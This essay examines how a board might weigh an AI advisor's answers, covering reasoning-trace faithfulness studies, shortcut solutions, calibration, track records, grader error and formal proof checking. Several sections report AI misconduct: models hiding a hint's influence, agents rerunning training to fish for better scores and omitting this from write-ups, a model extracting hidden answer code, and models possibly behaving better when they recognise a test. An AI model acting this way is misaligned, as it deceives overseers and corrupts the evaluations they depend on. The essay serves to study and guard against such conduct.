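An explanation written after the answer must meet the same conditions before the board can treat it as a report of how the advisor reached that answer. It is less likely to meet them, because the model has already answered. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment that inserted fragments of reasoning into models' traces. One fragment was an instruction to leave Einstein out of the answer because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. The fragments changed the answers, but the models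 did not disclose this.

### Planted hints

Researchers can't read a model's reasoning directly, so they usually test faithfulness by adding something to the prompt that could change the answer and checking whether the model mentions its influence. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. If a model chose D only when it saw the hint, the hint had probably caused the switch. A second model then graded the first model's written reasoning, counting it as faithful only if it described the hint's influence and didn't just repeat the hint.

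DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, described the professor's influence in 59% of such cases, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without that training. When the hint was a black square next to one of the options, R1's rate was 25%. A board member is far more likely to question an answer than to mark an option with a black square, but when the user simply asked "Are you sure?", no model's rate was much above zero.

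Also in 2025, Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of hint and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it used 25% of the time and R1 did so 39% of the time. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) tested the same six kinds on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and found 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the wrong answer that a hint suggested. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with individual rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rate was 79% when the hint was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, 54% when it was attributed to a professor, and 36% when it was a claim that the model had chosen the same option before.

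The rise from 39% to 69.7% is not evidence of progress, because Young's hints were more explicit and the result also depends on how the traces are graded. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young applied three grading methods to the same traces. A keyword search counted 74.4% as faithful, and adding a panel of AI graders raised that to 82.6%. The 69.7% came from a stricter grader that checked whether the answer had depended on the hint. One Qwen model ranked first of the 12 models under the panel but seventh under the stricter grader.

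Most users see less of a model's reasoning than the graders did. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that models mentioned the hint only in the trace in 55.4% of the cases where it had influenced them, and in neither the trace nor the answer in 11.8%. A board that reads only the answer would miss most of these influences. Lack and colleagues point out that many products hide the trace or replace it with a summary by a smaller model, so the board may be unable to read the original.

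Commercial models have the same problem. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, added a false hint to 100 medical exam questions. ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the hinted answer 74% to 85% of the time. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of the false-hint cases, while those of the other two almost never did. The hint claimed that a particular option was correct, so following it may have been more reasonable than it looks, but a reader of an explanation that left out the hint would still have thought the answer was based on the symptoms.

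In another test, Afolabi and colleagues blacked out each element that a model's explanation relied on, one at a time. The answer changed only about 10% of the time. They take this as a sign that the stated reasons often weren't the real ones. That doesn't always follow, because a sound diagnosis based on four symptoms may still hold when any one is removed.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the whole method of planting hints. A model does many computations in parallel, so any prose account of them has to leave things out, and a trace that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* treats the trace as a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning. A reader can learn a lot from such a scratchpad even if it doesn't record every influence. This is a good reply to anyone who calls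 the models dishonest, but it doesn't help the board much. If a member's wording suggested that the board hoped to avoid a repair, and that wish affected the answer, the trace might not show it.

### Steps that look alike

A trace can also mislead by including steps that made no difference. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each step mattered by restarting a model 50 times from each point in its trace and counting how often it reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, the model twice stopped to say that it might have made an error, and nothing in the wording showed which check mattered. The first check didn't change the chance of reaching its final answer. During the second, the model found a wrong sign in the position of a point, and the chance rose from 52% to 94%.

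AI graders that read the traces did better than chance at picking out the steps that mattered, but fell well short of what the data allowed. A grader trained for the task did reasonably well on traces that ended in a wrong answer and poorly on those that ended in a right one. These were small Qwen models doing mathematics, and larger systems may differ. Still, the result weakens one reason for trusting a long trace, which is that it looks thorough. Courts give an agency credit for thoroughness, but a board that gives an advisor credit for visible double-checks may be counting steps that did not affect the answer.

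An answer can be right even when the reasoning trace is invalid. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, 2026) trained very small models on artificial word problems for which a program can check every step. On problems harder than any in the training data, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid trace. More than half of those traces had no fault in form or arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities, so checking the arithmetic would not have revealed the error.

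When Puduppully and colleagues trained models on reasoning traces that belonged to other problems, the models still answered 82% of problems of familiar difficulty correctly, without generating any valid traces. These models were small and may not behave like a modern advisor, but the experiment shows that text can help a model reach an answer without being a reason for it. If an engineer finds a mistake in the advisor's trace, the board should lower its confidence in the answer, but it shouldn't conclude that the opposite is true.

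### Right answers by shortcuts

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for a different defect in much stronger models. They asked how often a model reaches a correct answer by guessing, searching or recalling a formula instead of deriving it as the problem requires. Eleven models produced 3,528 solutions to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. A panel of three AI graders checked these for shortcuts without seeing the correct answers, and no model graded its own work.

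Depending on the model, between 8.2% and 44.1% of correct answers came from a shortcut. Models took shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems, and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. In physics, most shortcuts were formulas the model guessed because they looked plausible or familiar, and then fitted to the problem.

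The graders made many mistakes. On 300 solutions, each labelled by one specialist with a doctorate, the panel agreed with the specialist 75.4% of the time. It missed 39% of the shortcuts the specialists found and flagged 17% of the solutions they considered clean. Ren and colleagues therefore regard their rates as lower bounds. That is safe only where shortcuts are common, because at these error rates false alarms would outnumber misses if fewer than about 30% of solutions contained a shortcut.

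A shortcut is also not always a reason to doubt the answer. One problem gave a 32-digit number and asked for the six consecutive primes that multiply to it. The model estimated their size, tested the numbers nearby and found them. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it bypassed the number theory that the problem was meant to test. But a decision-maker could check the answer by multiplying the primes. A guessed formula for the strength of a gate arm is a greater risk to the dam board because it is harder to confirm.

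It would be more useful for the board to know whether a solution without shortcuts is more likely to be correct. Ren and colleagues don't report this directly, but the answer follows from the rates they report.

| Model | Correct answers | No shortcut found, when correct | No shortcut found, when wrong | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48% | 79% | 77% | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44% | 92% | 81% | 1.1 |
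| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42% | 79% | 79% | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34% | 76% | 54% | 1.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 56% | 38% | 1.5 |

For the seven most accurate of the eleven models, the ratio is close to 1, so a solution that looks properly derived is hardly more likely to be right than one that doesn't. Weaker models tend to guess when they are stuck, and their guesses usually fail, so a shortcut is a better sign that their answer is wrong. The graders' mistakes probably pull all these ratios towards 1. The graders also looked for shortcuts, not ordinary errors, so a specialist who checked each step might learn much more.

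Ren and colleagues also tried telling models not to take shortcuts and allowing them to say they could not solve a problem rigorously. With the strictest wording, the share of solutions with shortcuts fell from 22.3% to 6.9%, and the share of correct answers fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The models declined to answer 22.5% of the problems. The share of answers that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell only slightly, from 34.7% to 31.3%. The dam board could add a similar instruction to its question, since it would be better off knowing that the advisor has no derivation than reading an improvised one.

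### What visible reasoning does to readers

Lack and colleagues doubt that readers give explanations the right amount of weight. Their argument is conceptual and rests on other people's experiments, mostly in medicine. They argue that a reasoning trace with phrases like "upon reconsidering the evidence" resembles a person thinking, which gives readers who already believe computers are objective and superior a second reason to defer. In one study they describe, some clinicians saw an explanation that contradicted known medical facts and concluded that "the model must know something I don't".

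Results from controlled experiments are mostly similar. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025), 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. Adding an explanation made them rely more on the model's answers, both right and wrong. In a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with the help of an AI model. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when the model was systematically biased. It still fell by 9.1 points when they were also given explanations marking the areas of the X-ray the model had used, which should have exposed the bias.

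Explanations don't always have this effect. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) suggested in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit. They tested this in five studies with 731 participants, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Overreliance, or accepting advice that is wrong, fell when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check. Seeing whether a highlighted path runs through a wall is much quicker than solving a large maze. The explanation saved little work if the maze was small or if the explanation itself was hard to follow.

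*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) concluded that an explanation improves decisions only as far as it lets people verify the AI's answer, and that describing how the AI reasoned is not enough. It added that in most tasks the answer is hard to verify whatever the explanation, which would explain why many studies had found no benefit from explanations.

Later work largely supports the idea that explanations help when they give people something to check. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. The clinicians' X-ray markings, by contrast, were of little use for checking the diagnosis. But even when checking is easy, it helps only the people who do it. Lack and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see one of Google's AI summaries click through to a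 source, and an experiment in which citations raised trust even when they were random.

The effect of an explanation also depends on the reader's expertise. Lack and colleagues describe experiments on skin diagnosis in which explanations made lay people more inclined to follow the AI uncritically, while experienced physicians were better at resisting its mistakes. An explanation of a buckling calculation may therefore help an engineer but mislead the board.

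### Would a wrong answer come with equally good reasoning?

The board can treat the quality of the advisor's reasoning as separate evidence. If the reasoning is equally convincing whether the answer is right or wrong, the likelihood ratio is 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the members find the advisor's explanation convincing for 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. The ratio is then about 1.06, so a convincing explanation would raise the board's estimate that the gate is unsafe from 67% to 68%.

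A board member can test how much the advisor's arguments show by asking it, in a separate session, to make the best case that the gate will hold. If the board finds that case as persuasive as the original warning, the members can't judge this advisor by its arguments. The comparison is imperfect, because a model that argues a side on request may write differently from one that has made an honest mistake. (Debate develops the same idea by having a second AI argue the other side.) Old cases with known answers make a better test. Someone can mix the advisor's explanations of its right and wrong answers and see whether the members can tell them apart.

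A specialist may be able to tell explanations for right answers from explanations for wrong ones when the board can't. Suppose an engineer finds a serious error in 60% of the explanations for wrong answers and mistakenly reports one in 10% of the explanations for right answers. She is then 2.25 times as likely (90% versus 40%) to find nothing wrong if the warning is right than if it is wrong. If she finds nothing wrong, the board's estimate rises from 67% to 82%. If she finds an error, it falls to 25%. The same explanation changed the estimate by only one percentage point when nobody could check it. A machine-checked proof is more reliable and needs no specialist to follow the steps, but few questions about steel gates allow one.

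Another AI system, or the same one in a new session, is a cheaper but less reliable checker. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) had models look for illogical steps in their own earlier solutions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged all 13 solutions in which people had confirmed a blatant error, but it also flagged 40 of the other 56. An engineer can best use an AI checker's objections to decide where to look first.

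Lack and colleagues would go further and discourage people from asking AI systems for their reasons. They compare AI with drugs, which doctors can prescribe on the evidence of good trials without knowing exactly how they work. This is sensible advice for a board that would read the explanation alone and become more confident. But it would also deprive the engineer of the only text in which she could find the mistake. The board could instead write down its estimate before anyone opens the explanation, send the explanation to her, and change the estimate only for something she could check.

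## What does a track record show?

The dam board's estimate depends on how often the advisor flags unsafe gates (90%) and safe ones (5%). Such figures can come from a record of how the advisor's earlier answers turned out. Courts seek the same information under *Daubert* when they ask how often an expert's method is wrong. The board also needs a record to apply the argument for always following the better-informed advisor, because without one it can't tell how much more often the advisor is right.

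### What makes a record usable

The board could build a record from old gates whose condition became known later, after a flood, a load test or a dismantling. It would give the advisor each gate's file as it stood beforehand and compare the answer with the outcome. The results are usable if:

- the advisor had no way of knowing the outcome when it answered;
- someone with no stake in the score graded the answers;
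- the old questions resemble the one the board faces now;
- the same version of the system answered them.

A language model may already have known the outcome from reading investigators' published reports on dam failures in training. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, tried to avoid this problem by asking physicists for research problems with unpublished answers. They collected 50, and a typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 with web access and 46 without it. Many of the problems need formulas from papers that the models could not look up without web access, so Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised large parts of the literature. They still can't rule out leaks, because some of the physicists had used AI tools to work out their solutions.

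The board also needs to see the results for safe and unsafe gates separately. If one gate in ten is unsafe, a system that calls every gate safe is right 90% of the time, but its answers have a likelihood ratio of 1. The board's advisor is right 94.5% of the time, only 4.5 percentage points more, but its warning multiplies the odds that a gate is unsafe by 18.

### Calibration

An advisor is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of all the gates it gives a 70% chance of failing, about 70% should fail. To test this, the board would group the advisor's past answers by stated probability and count the failures in each group. If the advisor gave 100 gates a 90% chance of failing and only 70 failed, it is overconfident, and the board should read its "90%" as roughly 70%. Seven failures among only ten gates would be weaker evidence, because even with a perfectly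 calibrated advisor, seven or fewer would fail about 7% of the time.

A calibrated advisor can still be useless. If one gate in ten is unsafe, an advisor that gives every gate a 10% chance of failing is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the board tell safe gates from unsafe ones. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, penalises this. It averages the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the gate fails, 0 if it holds), so lower scores are better. Answering 10% every time scores 0.09. An advisor that said 67% for the gates the board's advisor flags and 1.2% for the rest would be equally well calibrated but score 0.04.

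Calibration also depends on the mix of cases. Suppose a developer tests the advisor on a set of gates, half of them unsafe. With a likelihood ratio of 18, a warning is right 95% of the time in that set, so an advisor that attaches "95%" to its warnings looks calibrated. Among ordinary gates, the same warning is right only 67% of the time. The board should therefore find out what share of the test cases were unsafe before it relies on a stated probability.

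An advisor that answers only in words is harder to test than one that gives probabilities. Without web access, GPT-6 Astra wrongly rejected two of the physics problems as impossible. If the model had given a probability, readers could have seen how certain its answer was and later included that probability in its track record.

### No errors in 300 answers

A short record, even a perfect one, proves less than it seems to. An advisor with a true error rate of p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of answering n questions in a row correctly. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 answers without an error, the error rate could still be about 1%. At any higher rate, a run of 300 correct answers would happen less than 5% of the time, which is what a 95% confidence level means here.

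| Answers checked | Errors found | Error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
| 50 | 0 | 5.8% |
| 50 | 1 | 9.1% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

Astra's 49 out of 50 is therefore compatible with an error rate as high as 9%. That limit holds only for questions drawn from the same population as the 50 problems, which were not a random sample of physics because the organisers mostly invited experts they knew.

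These limits strongly affect the board's estimate. Suppose the advisor catches 90% of unsafe gates and has never raised a false alarm on a sound one. If the record covers 300 sound gates, the false-alarm rate is at most about 1%, and a gate it warns about has at least a 91% chance of being unsafe. If the record covers only 30, the rate could be as high as 9.5%, and that chance could be as low as 51%. Gates built to the same drawing are also weaker evidence than the same number of gates built to different drawings, because an advisor that understands the drawing will probably get all of them right.

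### New versions

Developers often replace their models, and each new version starts without a track record. Outside testers have little time to build one. In September 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had ten business days of access to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and tested it on five tasks. In June, METR had run Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. Its assessment relied partly on the trend across earlier models.

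Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also cites experience with earlier models as one reason to think that current models have no severe, pervasive misalignment (aims or tendencies their developers did not intend) that the company has missed. But it notes as a limitation that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

The dam board doesn't have to rely on the old version's record, because it can test the new version on the same old cases. This stops working once the outcomes are public. The research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that newer models, which had probably seen that recent paper, came out before the write-up was finished. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score by partly reconstructing the recent paper's method, which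 it did not mention. A board that wants to retest every version should keep some of its outcomes unpublished.

### Unfamiliar questions

Mistakes may be concentrated in questions that differ slightly from familiar ones. One problem in *TheoPhysEval* changed a published calculation from five spacetime dimensions to four. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used the published formulas, which are valid only in five dimensions. Claude Opus 5.5, which solved 46 of the 50 problems, made a similar mistake on another one, using starting data from a published paper instead of the data given in the question. The dam board's advisor could make the same kind of mistake by applying a standard formula to an unusual gate.

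Astra's one failure with web access was on a problem that gave a curve and asked for an equation that would produce it, the reverse of the usual task. None of the five systems solved it. A physicist with another question of this kind should not expect Astra to be right 98% of the time.

The board could ask an engineer which features of its gate matter, such as the type of steel or a repaired weld, and count only the old gates that share them. The record would become more relevant but shorter. If only 20 of 300 gates qualified, a perfect score would be consistent with an error rate as high as 14%, instead of 1%.

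### Questions that someone can grade

A track record contains only questions that someone could grade, and those are often the easier ones. Hong, Burnham and Bye note in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) that benchmarks are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the test. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of game-like puzzles. Hong and colleagues gave Astra and other models tasks from their own workplace, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and judged the results as they would judge a colleague's. Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did best, averaging 65%.

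The gap may be wider in research. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that most tests of AI research agents use narrow tasks with verifiable results. In its two case studies of unpublished research questions, agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results.

Chandra and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own test. A physicist reaches a calculation with a definite answer only late in the work, after choosing a theory and a question to answer with it. The dam board could easily grade an advisor's answer to "What load would buckle this arm?" but would have more trouble grading an answer to "What else could make the gate fail?" An advisor with a perfect record on buckling could still fail to think of a corroded hinge.

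Selection can also make an advisor look worse than it is. Owners are more likely to test gates they are worried about, so the cases with known outcomes may be harder than the board's own cases.

### Graders who know less than the advisor

Once an advisor is better than the people grading it, many of its apparent mistakes will be the graders' mistakes. *TheoPhysEval* initially marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When consulted, the physicists who had supplied the problems found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answer matched the corrected solution in every one of these cases.

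Faulty grading also affects other tests. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-graded models' answers on leading physics benchmarks and found broken evaluations. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI, in its latest reviews of eight benchmarks, verified one, judged three to be flawed, and did not have enough information to assess the other four.

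Suppose an answer key is wrong on 6% of questions and the advisor on 1%, with independent errors. Over 1,000 questions, they will disagree about 69 times, and the key will be wrong in about 59 of those. The advisor will score about 93% although it is right 99% of the time, and a board that trusts the score will give its advice too little weight.

Rechecking only the disagreements introduces the opposite bias, because if the expert and the advisor make the same mistake, nobody looks again and the answer counts as correct. This is a particular risk in *TheoPhysEval*, where some of the experts had help from AI. Graders can reduce it by also rechecking a random sample of the answers on which everyone agreed. The dam board has less to worry about where a physical test decided the outcome, because it takes little expertise to see that a gate has buckled.

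### Competence and honesty

An advisor is competent if it can find the right answer, and honest if it reports what it found, including evidence against its conclusion. A good record on checked questions is evidence of both if the advisor behaves the same way when nobody is checking. If it can tell which answers someone will check, the checked questions are not a fair sample of the rest, and the rule of three does not apply to the unchecked ones, however many answers the board has graded.

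Epoch AI's test shows how misleading an AI system's report on its own work could be if nobody checks it. Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of computing time each on AI chips to develop training methods that matched a human one, which lets a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. Both write-ups implied success, but Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much Sol's method slowed training, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

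According to Owen and Bye, the models struggled to make progress and started repeating nearly identical training runs, so that chance would eventually produce a better score. If scores follow the usual bell curve, the best of ten runs of a worthless method will average about 1.5 standard deviations above its true score. The transcripts show that both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention its reruns at all in its own. Both models also barely acknowledged in their write-ups the existing work behind their methods.

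Owen and Bye leave open whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence, and they say the write-ups were not directly untrue. A board that checks advice sentence by sentence could therefore find every sentence accurate and still not learn that the advisor left out the nine analyses in which the gate held. The board should ask how many analyses the advisor ran and have someone compare the answer with the computer's logs.

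Cheating can also make a model's record unclear. In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model completes half the time. Sol exploited flaws in the tests or broke their rules more often than any public model METR had evaluated in the same way. In one task it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted these attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR does not consider any of these figures robust.

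METR nevertheless found the detected misconduct somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. METR would be more worried if future models showed much less misconduct, since they might have learned to hide it. The dam board would have the same problem with an advisor that nobody had ever caught misleading anyone. If a deceptive advisor would be as likely as an honest one to have that record, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the record gives the board no evidence that the advisor is honest.

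METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report reached a similar conclusion about a whole company's evidence. Anthropic had argued that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed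 the review but removed nothing from it.

One reason to doubt such evidence is that a model may recognise a test and behave better during it. This was METR's main disagreement with an earlier Anthropic report in March 2026, and Anthropic lists it among the limitations of the August report. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game alignment tests.

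METR was assessing the risk of catastrophe, and its review gives no particular reason to think that a model would lie about a spillway gate. But the dam board consults the advisor because it is more capable than the board's members, so the board can't be reassured by limited capabilities the way METR was.

The board can at least make it harder for the advisor to tell when someone will check its answers. It can mix old cases with known outcomes into its live questions, in the same format, and have an engineer check a random sample of the live answers. This works best for routine questions. If the board asks whether to evacuate a town tonight, the advisor can probably tell that this is not an old case, so its 300 correct answers about routine inspections are weaker evidence of how it will answer.

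## Which claims can be checked without trusting the advisor?

The dam board can use an independent check, such as a load test, to assess the gate directly, without having to judge the advisor by its consistency, stated reasoning or track record. Such a check can work even when the advisor knows far more than the board, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it.

### Checking and finding

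Suppose someone wants two whole numbers, both greater than 1, that multiply to 8,051. They could try dividing by each prime number in turn, which fails 22 times before they reach 83. But anyone given the answer, 83 × 97, can confirm it with one multiplication, without trusting whoever supplied it. The difference in effort grows with the size of the numbers. A laptop can multiply two numbers of several hundred digits in an instant, while finding them from their product is so hard that much of the internet's security has relied on that difficulty.

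It is usually easier to confirm that something exists than that it doesn't. If the advisor reports a crack in a gate's left arm, 40 centimetres from the hinge, an inspector can go and look, but confirming a report that the arms have no cracks means examining all of both arms. A warning that gives a specific cause may be much easier to check than an all-clear, though a gate without that crack could still fail for another reason.

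The board could face claims that call for six kinds of check:

| Check | Example of a claim | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Have a computer check a formal proof | In the standard equations, an arm of this size and steel buckles at 200 tonnes | Whether the real arm matches the equations |
| Run a test | The gate opens fully in four minutes | Whether it would do so in a flood |
| Trace a citation | The last inspection report mentions corrosion | Whether the inspector was right |
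| Repeat a measurement | The steel is 14 millimetres thick | Whether it is thinner somewhere else |
| Ask a second expert | The repaired weld is as strong as the original | Whether both experts made the same mistake |
| Wait | The gate will last another ten winters | Very little, but the answer comes too late |

The first four can work even if the advisor is lying. A second expert only gives the board somebody else to trust.

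### The Riemann hypothesis in Lean

The strongest checks are in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, describes where the zeta function can equal zero, which has consequences for the spacing of the prime numbers. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. Reading it nonstop at a line a second would take more than six months. The next day, the volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematical library certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof was correct.

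They could do this so quickly because the proof was formal. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A program called a proof checker accepts each step only if it follows, by a fixed rule, from the axioms or from something already proved. If any necessary step fails, so does the proof. Like multiplying 83 by 97, checking the steps takes no insight. It also doesn't require knowing who wrote the proof.

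Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by a mathematician who works with Lean, had set out four questions to ask before believing such a claim:

1. Does the formal statement mean what people think it means?
2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors?
3. Does the code prove that statement and not some other one?
4. Do proof checkers accept the proof?

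Computers can answer the last three. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same exported proof. Two independent tools confirmed that the proof's main theorem was exactly the library's statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Several checkers then accepted the proof, including some written by outsiders in other programming languages. Using different checkers helped because a proof that exploited a bug in one would probably fail in another, and Lean had recently had a bug of the kind that can let a false proof through. Two of the checkers have also been formally proved never to accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound. All the checkers read a file containing only the proof, so malicious code hidden in the original could not have interfered with them.

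Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran many of these checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose AI had helped find the proof. His *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) provides the exported proof and the commands for checking it, so others don't have to trust results obtained with that company's tool. The fastest check takes less than four minutes on a large computer with about 50 gigabytes of memory free.

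Only people can answer the first question. In Lean's library, the hypothesis is a few lines stating that if the zeta function is zero at a number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. Specialists in both Lean and number theory had vetted this wording. It was also older than the proof, since *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already described a formal statement of the hypothesis. So neither Alpöge nor Claude could have chosen an easier statement and passed it off as the famous one.

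A small error in a formal statement can change its meaning. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is 3 or more. The version looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 among the natural numbers and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The opposite mistake would be more dangerous, because it could make a statement trivially true, and a checker would then accept a correct proof that doesn't establish the intended theorem.

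In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematics papers, 290 of which came with Lean code. In about 38 of those, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came "with Lean code" could easily have assumed so. Some statements are also very hard to read. When the company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, the definitions behind the statement took about 5,600 lines, and Xena had not met anyone who had carefully checked those for the most unusual groups.

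The dam board could use a proof checker to confirm a calculation of the load at which an arm of its gate buckles. This would show that the result follows from the equations and the numbers, but not that the numbers describe the actual gate. To check that, the board would have to send someone to measure the steel, whereas specialists could check what a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis means by reading a few lines and the definitions behind them.

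### A discovery that outsiders cannot test

In early December 2026, governments and companies asked the public to believe a technical claim without seeing the reasons for it. On December 2, three US agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but one of them, the National Security Agency, urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers.

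Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had made the discoveries. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the new post-quantum standards do not share the weaknesses.

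Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use. Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that the HAWK attack is extremely easy to verify, because anyone can run the code against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovers secret keys. The AES attack is harder to confirm because it only makes a difficult computation somewhat faster. A computer-checked proof in Lean could help, but experts would still have to check that it proved the right statement.

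Withholding the method can therefore make even an easily checked claim impossible for outsiders to check. Sometimes, though, a method can be demonstrated without being revealed. Someone with a secret method for factoring large numbers could prove that it works by factoring a number chosen by a sceptic. The companies could demonstrate their cryptographic attack in a similar way if it is practical, but doing so would reveal which algorithm was weak. If the attack still takes too much computing power to carry out, which they have not disclosed, they could not demonstrate it this way.

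Outsiders had to rely on third parties instead. On December 3, Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and "valid" and concerned algorithms in use. He too saw no immediate threat. How much this confirmation is worth depends on how his agency reached its view. To use invented numbers, if its own cryptographers had tested the result, and would confirm 95% of real discoveries and 5% of mistaken ones, their confirmation would multiply the odds that the discovery is real by 19. If the agency had mostly passed on what the Americans told it, it might also confirm 80% of mistaken discoveries, and its confirmation would multiply the odds by only about 1.2. Whitehouse said that the agency had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms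 new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*), and he didn't describe any testing by the agency itself.

The true figure is probably somewhere in between. The NSA's warning is also evidence, because the agency employs people who can understand such a result, doesn't sell AI models, and would be badly embarrassed if the discovery turned out to be a mistake. Edoardo Persichetti, who has done research in mathematical cryptography, called such a warning "quite rare" in an interview for Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, and an agency that seldom issues such warnings cannot have issued many false ones. Both companies found weaknesses, but this adds less evidence than it might seem to, because they did not disclose whether they had found the same ones.

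A bank can know that a discovery is valid without knowing whether its own systems are exposed. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that the experts who could explain the problem are staying quiet, and argues that the government should brief cryptographers and let them talk. Each independent cryptographer who examined the result and spoke freely would add more than another company endorsing the warning.

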